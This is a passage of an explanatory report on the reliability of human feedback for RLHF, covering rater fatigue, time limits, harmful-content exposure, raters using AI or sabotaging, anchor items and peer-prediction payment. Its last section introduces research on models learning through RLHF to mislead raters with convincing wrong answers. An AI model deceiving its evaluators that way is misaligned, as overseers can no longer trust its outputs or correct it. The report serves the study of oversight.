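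A kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high, though. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other about 95% of the time, but only on comparisons they had discussed. Three people who each spend 10 or 20 seconds on a tweet will rarely reach the same tweet within a minute of each other unless they start together and work at the same pace. These students did so 901 times, so they may have been sitting in the same room and talking about the tweets. Energy levels also seem unlikely to explain why kappa fell from 0.98 to 0.80 within an hour and then didn't fall further for the rest of the day.

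The long gaps came mostly in later batches. On average, the students labelled the same tweet less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. By then they had also done more labelling and were close to their end-of-semester exams. Their standards may have drifted, so that they would have judged a tweet differently than before. Scheduling, fatigue and drift all got worse together, so the data can't fully separate their effects. Comparing long and short gaps within the same batch would help. So would having raters relabel a few training tweets at the start of every batch, which the researchers also suggest.

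Annotators agreed about as much on longer tweets, and on tweets that were harder to identify as Setswana, as they did on the others. This counts against the idea that later tweets were simply harder to label, although neither measure would detect irony, which the researchers say often makes it difficult to tell negative tweets from neutral ones.

Tiredness from labelling seems unlikely to have caused the long decline. At about ten seconds per tweet, each student labelled for only about ten hours between mid-March and late May. Boredom is more plausible, and so is pressure from coursework, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines.

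The study is weak evidence about RLHF. It covers only three students at one university. Sorting a tweet also takes seconds, whereas comparing two long answers takes minutes. The researchers measured agreement rather than accuracy, and three tired people who label a batch together may make the same mistakes.

### Long watches and long shifts

Better-controlled evidence comes from other jobs that require people to make the same judgement hundreds of times. During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They also got worse after half an hour, and psychologists have since found this "vigilance decrement" in many laboratory tasks. Because of such findings, British guidance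 for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

In real work, accuracy doesn't always fall as people go longer without a break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed decisions by 360 specialists on mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists found cancers at the same rate whether they had just returned from a break or had examined 200 women's mammograms without one. Over that stretch, the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The pattern held when two specialists read the same set of mammograms in opposite orders, so it did not come from easier cases appearing later.

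Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists became more reluctant to recall anyone, but no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In England, this reluctance does not seem to have reduced the number of cancers detected. In a similar Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers fell by 5%.

A similar change could affect raters who mark AI replies as safe or unsafe. If they flagged 30% fewer replies by the end of a session, as the English specialists did with recalls, a reward model would learn from two standards. Comparisons should be affected less, since the rater has to pick one of two answers however strict they are.

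The English specialists, unlike most of the laboratory subjects, controlled their own pace and breaks. Evidence from airport baggage screening also suggests that this control matters. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. But performance declined over a session when bags came through quickly.

Results from whole working days are less encouraging. According to the review *Errors in Radiology*, 29% of the serious errors that trainee radiologists made on 12-hour night shifts came in the last two hours, about twice the hourly rate of the first ten. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which radiologists read 60 bone scans at the start or end of a day's work. They detected fewer fractures at the end, and trainees declined more than senior staff. The same review notes that some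 older studies of chest X-rays found such a decline and others did not.

A larger study, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), examined errors in a practice that read 2.9 million scans remotely. Accuracy fell towards the end of shifts, according to Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error*. But absolute differences in this field can be very small. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for the most common types of scan.

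*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where the share of emergency reports that needed correction was slightly lower at night than during the day. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after. Its night staff also handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, so it isn't clear whether rest or the lighter workload explains the lower rate.

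Scoring spoken English tests is probably the closest parallel to rating AI answers. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four schedules. They scored about 14,000 recordings, and the researchers measured accuracy on the 5,446 that had a known correct score. Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. A six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency.

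Some people improve during a session. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites several crowdsourcing studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end, as people learned the task. A session that ends too soon may therefore waste some of the benefit of practice. The best length probably depends on the task, and a developer could find it by randomly assigning raters to sessions of different lengths and measuring their accuracy on items with known answers.

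### The dispute over decision fatigue

Some psychologists argue that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse, which they call decision fatigue. The best-known evidence is a study of Israeli parole judges, who were much more likely to release prisoners early in the day or after a meal break. Critics replied that the study probably overestimated the effect, and later research on judges has produced mixed results.

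Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, looked for decision fatigue in two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 in the morning and 8.0% at 4 in the afternoon, while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. But antibiotics for colds and X-rays for back pain, which the researchers chose because earlier work had linked them to decision fatigue, showed no consistent trend. Soldiers who come at 4 may also differ from those who come at 8, since someone who wakes up too ill for duty will probably not wait until the afternoon.

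*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) used records from a Swedish national medical helpline to compare tired and rested nurses who were taking calls at the same time. The helpline assigns callers to nurses more or less at random, so when shifts overlap, a nurse near the end of a morning shift gets the same mix of callers as one who has just started. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They had predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and fall back more often on the rating they usually gave. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect.

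The helpline study is more convincing, because its design was stronger and the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. They accept that weaker effects, or effects limited to certain settings, remain possible, and RLHF could be one of those settings. A nurse with a worried caller on the line, or a specialist who knows that misreading a mammogram could be fatal, has more reason to keep concentrating than a rater comparing a 300th pair of holiday itineraries.

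### Time limits and disturbing material

Raters often lack the control over pace that the mammogram specialists had. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025) reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 69% of whom had to meet average time targets. More than half of those felt the targets were often too short for accurate work, and a third of them skipped or passed on tasks every week for that reason. One person had to review videos that could be three hours long but was paid for only five minutes. Another, on a different platform, had five minutes to read, grade and comment on something as long as an essay.

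The report also quotes raters on Google projects at GlobalLogic, a contractor. One of them, who checks facts all day with five minutes for each task, said she felt "like a factory worker for knowledge". Another worker recalled a manager telling raters they would lose their jobs if they didn't finish tasks faster.

The survey comes from a union campaigning for better conditions, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. It also covers other kinds of data work, such as rating search results. Even so, someone with a time limit of five minutes for an essay will have to judge it by its opening and layout.

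This is consistent with the Setswana and mammogram results, in which people sped up with no apparent loss of accuracy. They were faster because they had practised, and could still slow down for a hard case. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), a study of people scoring spoken language, the most accurate raters generally took longer than the least accurate and consulted the example responses more often.

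A developer with enough money could pay raters for however long a task takes, but it would then need some other way to tell whether a slow rater was being careful or idle.

Disturbing material is harder to deal with, because someone has to look at harmful outputs for the model to learn to avoid them. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people repeatedly exposed to violent or abusive content. Insomnia would make it harder to concentrate on later tasks. Confidentiality agreements also routinely stop workers from reporting harm, so a developer may not learn which of its raters are struggling.

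In the union's survey, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would be fired if they refused to sign a consent form for such content. One GlobalLogic contractor described queues that included suicide and child sexual abuse, which raters could leave only with a supervisor's permission. A rater with post-traumatic stress who feels unable to object will probably keep producing labels, and nothing in the data will distinguish those labels from others.

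### Breaks, rotation and more raters

The evidence for limiting the working day is clearer than the evidence for frequent compulsory breaks. Several studies found that accuracy fell late in long shifts, and the speech raters did best in two-hour sessions. Within a session, raters probably do better if they can choose when to stop. The mammogram specialists raised more false alarms just after a break, so interrupting them every 15 minutes would have added false alarms.

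Developers could also try to detect when raters are tired and send work to fresher ones. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing raters by their mood and fatigue, but tests the idea on simulated raters whose performance falls by a fixed amount as they tire, so the tests assume the effect that a developer would need to measure. Reducing the effort of each label is simpler. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, built a tool that displays the instructions and earlier examples next to each item. The ten people who tried it reported less mental effort than with a spreadsheet and took no longer.

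Rotating raters between tasks relieves boredom, but they lose some of the benefit of practice. One GlobalLogic rater in the union's report had become skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy and tone and enjoyed the work, but her tasks changed without warning and she now does something different every day. Rotation makes more sense for disturbing material. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at another Google contractor, suggests limiting raters' time on such material to between six months and a year, then transferring them at the same pay. The developer would then regularly lose its most experienced judges of harmful content and have to train replacements.

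Hiring more people reduces each person's hours but increases the total time spent on training. If nobody works more than two hours a day, the 66,700 hours of work in a million comparisons take 1,000 raters about 33 working days and 10,000 raters fewer than four. If each person needs ten hours of training and practice, the smaller group needs 10,000 hours in total, while the larger group needs 100,000, more than the labelling itself takes.

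Checking the larger group's work is an even bigger problem. Liu and colleagues thought an expert might need to inspect at least 100 labels to catch a rater who sometimes guesses. Each of the 10,000 raters would produce only 100, so experts would have to inspect every label in the campaign. With 1,000 raters, they would have to inspect at least a tenth. However, the smaller group would take nearly seven weeks, which gives raters more time to get bored and their standards more time to change.

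## Raters who use AI, guess or sabotage

Tired raters usually mean to do the job properly, but some raters deliberately click at random, ask a chatbot for the answer or pick the worse output. A developer can afford to replace these people, but it has to find them first, and it is hard to tell from a label how much effort the rater made.

### Why effort is hard to check

If a task has right answers, such as copying figures from a receipt, a supervisor can catch careless workers by checking a sample, but most comparisons of AI outputs have no certain answer. Suppose 73% of attentive people prefer the first beach-date summary, and raters toss a coin on a fifth of their items. The second summary then gets 31.6% of the labels: 21.6% from raters who prefer it and 10% from coin tosses. If the developer fined raters each time they chose the second summary, more than two thirds of the fines would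 be for honest answers. Half of the coin-toss labels would go unpunished because they were for the first summary.

Asking an expert to judge the same pairs is of limited help, because the expert's choices also depend on taste. If those choices follow the same 73–27 split, a careful rater will agree with the expert 61% of the time, and a rater who always tosses a coin will agree 50% of the time. The expert has to judge about 240 items for these two raters to be told apart with a 5% risk of error either way. On pairs that split people 60–40, the careful rater will agree with the expert only 52% of the time, and the expert has to judge almost 7,000 items.

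Real datasets include some clear-cut pairs, but checking even the 100 to 500 items per rater that Liu and colleagues estimated is a lot of work. As they point out, a company that can pay experts to do it could have them do the labelling instead, and then somebody would have to check the experts. The company also can't wait and trace faults in the trained model to one rater, because it trains on labels from many raters, often mixed with AI-generated data.

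### What contractors told 404 Media

In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of the three contractors Cox spoke to said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get thrown out. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person had found no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost", so the motive seems to have been boredom more than greed.

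An internal document forbids contractors, and the reviewers who check their work, to use AI. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software either, because the document describes it as unreliable, so they have to judge the overall pattern of a person's work. The ban on detectors is probably wise, since they look for a style of writing and many raters only choose between two answers. But a reviewer's suspicion is not proof, and some of the people dismissed may have done nothing wrong.

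Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies raters. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

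One saboteur acting alone would probably do little damage. Someone who always picks the worse output does twice as much damage as someone who guesses, because a guess is right half the time. But if 1% of raters did this on every item, the average margin between two outputs would shrink by only 2%. With several labels per item, the Dawid-Skene method could even use the saboteur's labels, since a person who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. Sabotage would matter more if many raters coordinated on one topic, or if the saboteur were one of the few people labelling a rare language.

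These accounts all come from anonymous people, none of whom gave a rate. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%.

### How often online workers use AI

Researchers have measured AI use among online workers who take surveys and do small tasks, who are not quite the same population as people who rate AI output for training. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI when asked to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a rate of about 30% for the same kind of task on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut the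 estimate from 28% to 16%. Of 31 workers whose AI use was almost certain, 11 admitted it.

The researchers had chosen summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for AI, so these rates are unlikely to hold for every task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an ordinary five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of workers on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Each figure comes from about 50 people, and they could not confirm their suspicions. Many of the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

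Only 67% of suspected AI users answered the survey's comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answered it easily, so Xu and Malkin think these workers may have let AI write their open answers while clicking carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. If raters asked to explain their choices did the same, they would submit random choices with polished justifications. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of the workers gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

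The newest estimate is much lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, by time, with 712,930 tasks those workers had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of the tasks, and the rate did not rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the cases.

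The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does, so the true rate could also be lower.

Workers got paid for 99.6% of the tasks in which they had used AI, including all 60 tasks that had a payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks. This doesn't prove that higher pay causes AI use, but it gives developers little reason to hope that generous wages alone will prevent it.

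None of these studies covers professional raters. A chatbot could save them the effort of comparing long answers, which would push the rate of AI use above 1%. But contractors who depend on a steady income have more to lose if caught than people taking a survey, which would push it down.

### When human labels come from a model

Raters who copy a good model can make the dataset worse, even though their own labels may become more accurate. In the earlier example of five independent raters with 70% accuracy, the majority was right 84% of the time. Suppose three of them copy the same model, which is right 80% of the time. Those three always outvote the other two, so the majority makes exactly the model's mistakes and its accuracy falls to 80%. But the average agreement between two raters rises from 58% to 73%, so by the usual measure the labels seem to have improved. Dawid-Skene would not help,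 because it would treat the three who copy as the most reliable.

Copying can also reverse a preference. If 60% of people prefer short replies but the model always picks the long one, long replies will win once 17% of raters copy the model. If the same raters guessed at random, short replies would still win. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the vote for short replies would fall only from 60% to 59.4%. At the rate that Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, it would fall to about 10%. The developer would then be paying people for the preferences of a model, perhaps an earlier version of the one it was training.

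AI can also influence labels when raters are allowed to use it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag the themes in quotes from community discussions, such as reasons for vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and were free to ignore them. They adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of tags changed. They felt more confident than people who worked without help, but they were no faster. The models also scored higher when graded against these labels than against unaided ones. A developer that tests an AI judge against human labels could likewise overestimate its accuracy if the raters saw AI suggestions.

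### Anchor items and repeated items

Developers most commonly check raters by mixing in anchor items whose answers they already know. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these items need nearly certain answers and must look like ordinary work. They find candidates by running a reward model over the comparisons and keeping those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its preference was strongest. Experts can then remove bad items. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, the selected items separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than the usual survey check, which inserts an instruction such as "Please select the first option".

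A handful of anchor items is not enough to separate careful raters from those who sometimes guess. Suppose careful raters get 98% of anchor items right, and raters who guess on a fifth of items get 88% right. If the developer uses ten anchor items and requires a perfect score, it will reject 18% of the careful raters and accept 29% of the guessers. With 100 anchor items and up to six errors allowed, it will reject fewer than 1% of the careful raters and accept about 5% of the guessers.

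Anchor items work only if the developer's answers are right. If the reward model used to select the items has learned to favour long answers, it will be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a rater who rejects the padded answer will fail the test. Easy anchor items also catch few raters who use AI, because chatbots answer easy questions well.

Assigning the same item to several raters exposes those who often disagree with the others, but some of them are honest dissenters rather than guessers. Giving a rater the same item twice avoids this problem and can also be much more sensitive to guessing. Under the model that Liu and colleagues use, if attentive raters repeat their choice 95% of the time, those who guess on a fifth of items will repeat theirs 86% of the time, a gap of nine percentage points. Comparing both kinds of rater with an expert, on pairs that split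 people 73–27, would give a gap of only two points.

If careful people repeat their choice only 68% of the time, as they did in the small ChatGPT study described earlier, the gap shrinks to less than four points. A rater who asks the same chatbot both times may look more consistent than a careful person.

### Paying raters to match their peers

Peer prediction, which economists introduced in 2005, pays raters according to how their labels relate to other people's, so it needs no answer key. Simply paying for agreement, however, can reward laziness. Suppose 95% of replies are safe, and careful raters label safe and unsafe replies correctly 90% of the time. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of replies. A rater who always says "safe" will agree with a careful one on 86%, and so will earn more without reading the replies.

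A better scheme also deducts pay for agreement unrelated to the reply being rated. The company pays $1 if a rater's label matches a peer's label on the same reply, and deducts $1 if it matches the peer's label on a different, randomly chosen reply. In the table, the first three raters have a careful peer. In the last row, both raters copy the same AI, which is as accurate as they are.

| Rater | Matches on the same reply | Matches on different replies | Average pay per reply |
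|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 76% | 6¢ |
| Always says "safe" | 86% | 86% | 0¢ |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0¢ |
| Copies an AI, as the peer does | 100% | 76% | 24¢ |

The scheme makes careful work pay better than lazy habits, but it pays best of all for copying the same AI.

Comparisons need a different version, because the answers to related comparisons depend on one another. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses three raters and three outputs, A, B and C. If the first rater says that A is better than B, they gain $2 if a second rater prefers C to B, and lose $2 if a third rater prefers C to A. A rater who prefers A has some reason to think that A is good and B is bad, so they might expect others to prefer C to B 60% of the time, but C to A only 40% of the time. Telling the truth then earns them 40¢ on average (0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $2), and lying loses them 40¢.

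Chen and colleagues proved that raters do best by answering honestly under this scheme when people's preferences are roughly transitive, meaning that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by an even larger margin. The proof also assumes that raters start with the same expectations and treat their own reaction as evidence of what others will think.

That last assumption fails for people who know they are in the minority. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer the longer reply, 20% always prefer the shorter one, and the developer shuffles the order. Under the scheme in the table, raters who like long replies match a random peer 80% of the time on the same item and 50% on different items, so they earn 30¢. Raters who like short replies match 20% and 50% of the time, so they lose 30¢. They would do better to report the majority's taste, but then the developer would not learn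 that a fifth of people prefer short replies.

Raters may also all settle on the same dishonest answer. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that standard peer prediction gives honest raters no reason to change their behaviour, but can also give none to raters who all report one fixed answer. It proposes a penalty for unanimity. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) analyses a scheme in which raters either report honestly or all give the same answer whatever they have seen, and shows that their reports disagree most when they are honest. A manager who treats rising agreement as a sign of quality could therefore be rewarding dishonest answers.

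Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted peer prediction to raters who copy AI. The developer has a model label the items, then applies the bonus and the penalty only among items that the model labelled the same way. If two raters copy that model exactly, they match as often on different items as on the same one, so their pay falls from 24¢ to zero. Careful raters in the example still earn about 5¢, because they agree with each other on some of the items that the model got wrong.

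The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers by replacing some raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed or mostly gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods, including Dawid-Skene. But some real raters scored below the average cheat, so a company that dismissed people on this score alone would lose some good ones. The method works best when the developer's model resembles the one the cheats use. It also pays nothing to an honest person who agrees with the model on everything. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reward the wrong people once models judge much better than humans, and today's models are far stronger than the ones they tested.

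### Bonus contracts

Once a developer has some measure of raters' effort, it can base pay on that measure. The simplest contract adds a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test, while a linear contract pays a little more for every item that passes. Liu and colleagues compared the two with an ideal case in which the developer could see exactly how careful each rater was. The loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract, where n is the number of items the developer checks, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the loss by three quarters under a linear contract and by a little over half under a fixed bonus.

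A fixed bonus does worse because raters have no reason to work harder than it takes to be fairly sure of passing. Many therefore end up close to the pass mark, where getting the bonus depends on luck. Raters dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it.

Even a linear contract can pay raters unfairly if it relies on a poor measure. Suppose a company repeats 100 comparisons and pays $1 for each one on which the rater gives the same answer twice. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items makes about $86. A careful rater with firm preferences makes $95, but an equally careful one who finds many pairs close might make $68. Someone who copies a chatbot that almost always repeats itself could make $98. The mathematics depends on effort being the only way to score well, which stopped being true when raters got access to chatbots.

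Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many tasks, since a few people account for most of the AI use. If the same is true of professional raters, a developer with 10,000 of them could use repeated items and peer scores to pick out the 500 most suspicious. Checking 100 items from each would take 50,000 expert judgements, whereas checking everyone would take a million. Honest people with unusual tastes would probably be overrepresented among those 500, so the developer should ask the people flagged to explain some of their choices before dismissing anyone.

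## Tasks that few people, or none, can judge

Having experts check suspicious raters works only if there are enough experts and they are right. On hard tasks, a developer may find too few people who understand the work, and those people may disagree. Some work is so long or subtle that nobody can judge it reliably in the time available. Higher pay can attract more experts, up to a point, but it does much less to resolve disagreement. A developer can also pay for more time on each judgement, but this helps only if a person with more time could find the answer.

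### Finding enough specialists

Suppose a developer wants specialists to judge answers to advanced questions, and each judgement takes two hours because the specialist has to work through the problem. If 500 specialists give five hours a week, they supply 130,000 hours a year, or 65,000 judgements. They would need more than 15 years to make a million judgements. To finish in one year, the developer would need about 7,700 specialists working the same hours. At $150 an hour, the wages would come to $300 million, which the largest developers could pay.

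Developers usually recruit through intermediaries. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), companies such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 hire programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for clients that include OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, so most of them must work very little or earn much less than $150 an hour.

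If Mercor spent its $4 million a day entirely on two-hour judgements at $150 an hour, it could buy a million of them in 75 days. So there is no general shortage of educated people willing to do this work, though there is one in narrow fields. Higher pay can attract more of the existing specialists in those fields, but training new ones takes years.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), about 40 physicists, mostly at Yale, checked questions in their own subfields. The team could review only 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in one question set, CritPt, because it lacked people with the right expertise for the rest.

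The available experts may also differ from those a developer would choose. Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people doing side work on top of a full-time job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find jobs. Many are probably good judges, but a busy surgeon has little reason to join them, and some of these workers will leave when the job market improves.

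There is little public evidence on how well intermediaries screen applicants. To test a specialist, another specialist has to write problems from the same field with trustworthy answers. Even a well-chosen expert may be given unsuitable work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, four journalists described their jobs in AI training. Darius Osborne, who checks AI-generated videos for Meta, felt he wasn't using his journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq, who worked for Invisible Technologies, had to compete for assignments paid by the task, and eventually stopped.

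Khaleda Khan's job at xAI made better use of her background. She corrected the company's chatbot when it made up facts about politics, crime and breaking news, and helped improve its Hindi and Urdu. After six months, xAI did not renew her contract. Four people's experiences can't show how often this happens. But when it does, the developer loses somebody who has learned where its model tends to go wrong, and has to train a replacement.

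### When qualified people disagree

The best evidence on disagreement among experts comes from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations in which physicians judged AI answers against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement recorded only whether an answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on a given criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

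Physicians judged that the answer met the criterion about 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), so kappa is roughly 0.37. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT reached a kappa of about 0.45 on a different task, so medical training evidently doesn't guarantee closer agreement.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences in overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement. Physicians also seemed to agree no more often within their own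 specialty, but this evidence is weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians had tagged some conversations as ambiguously worded or lacking context, and the odds of disagreement on these were 2.55 times as high as on conversations with no such uncertainty. The odds were no higher than usual where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear. A developer could add details such as the patient's age and medicines before asking physicians to judge, but this would remove only a small part of the disagreement, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

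Physicians disagree in ordinary practice too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examining breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of diagnoses overall but on only 48% of borderline ones. Developers who mostly send experts the cases that other raters found difficult should expect agreement closer to 48%.

### Mistakes in expert answers

Specialists still know far more than other people. Researchers showed this a few years ago with GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web.

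Random guessing would have scored 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The question writers had deliberately chosen problems that a web search wouldn't solve, so the gap would be smaller on most requests to a chatbot. On problems like these, though, extra time and a search engine did little to make up for missing expertise, and even the experts were often wrong.

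Experts' mistakes also get into answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 as originally released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The team also rejected questions for ambiguity, and some unresolved questions needed expertise it didn't have, so the three quarters it didn't accept as released did not necessarily have wrong answers.

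Reviews of the exam's physics questions have found different numbers of faulty ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers to 16 of the 99 questions it examined closely. Ansari and colleagues threw out 86 of 202, or 43%, and may have missed others because they checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Their count is higher partly because it includes questions with a missing assumption. In one CritPt challenge, for example, the writer asked for an energy without saying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

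These faults made a strong model look weak. The physicists examined 308 apparent errors across six question sets and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the model. A developer that trained on such answer keys would often penalise the model for correct answers, and might reject its best physicists if it used the keys as anchor items.

Experts make fewer mistakes if they have to explain their answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, required contributors to write out a full solution to each question they submitted, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Contributors found more errors, some major, once they could see one another's questions and solutions along with the answers AI models had given. But such checks take up scarce time. If a second specialist spent two hours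 on every label, the 500 specialists would need about 31 years to produce a million labels.

### Research that takes days to grade

Judging a research project takes much longer than judging an exam answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

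Reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but they drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets. In one project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".

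The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so hardly anybody could have been better qualified to judge this work. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Their reviews also took days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two projects. If each review took 16 hours, the 500 specialists could do about 8,000 a year, and few of those specialists would know the exact question as well as these reviewers did.

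Faster reviews are less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa would be about 0.33, close to the figure for the HealthBench physicians. A reward model trained on such decisions would learn something about research quality, but little from each decision.

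### Wrong answers that convince people

When raters can't check an answer properly, they may approve it because it sounds right. RLHF then rewards the model for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks with known correct answers.

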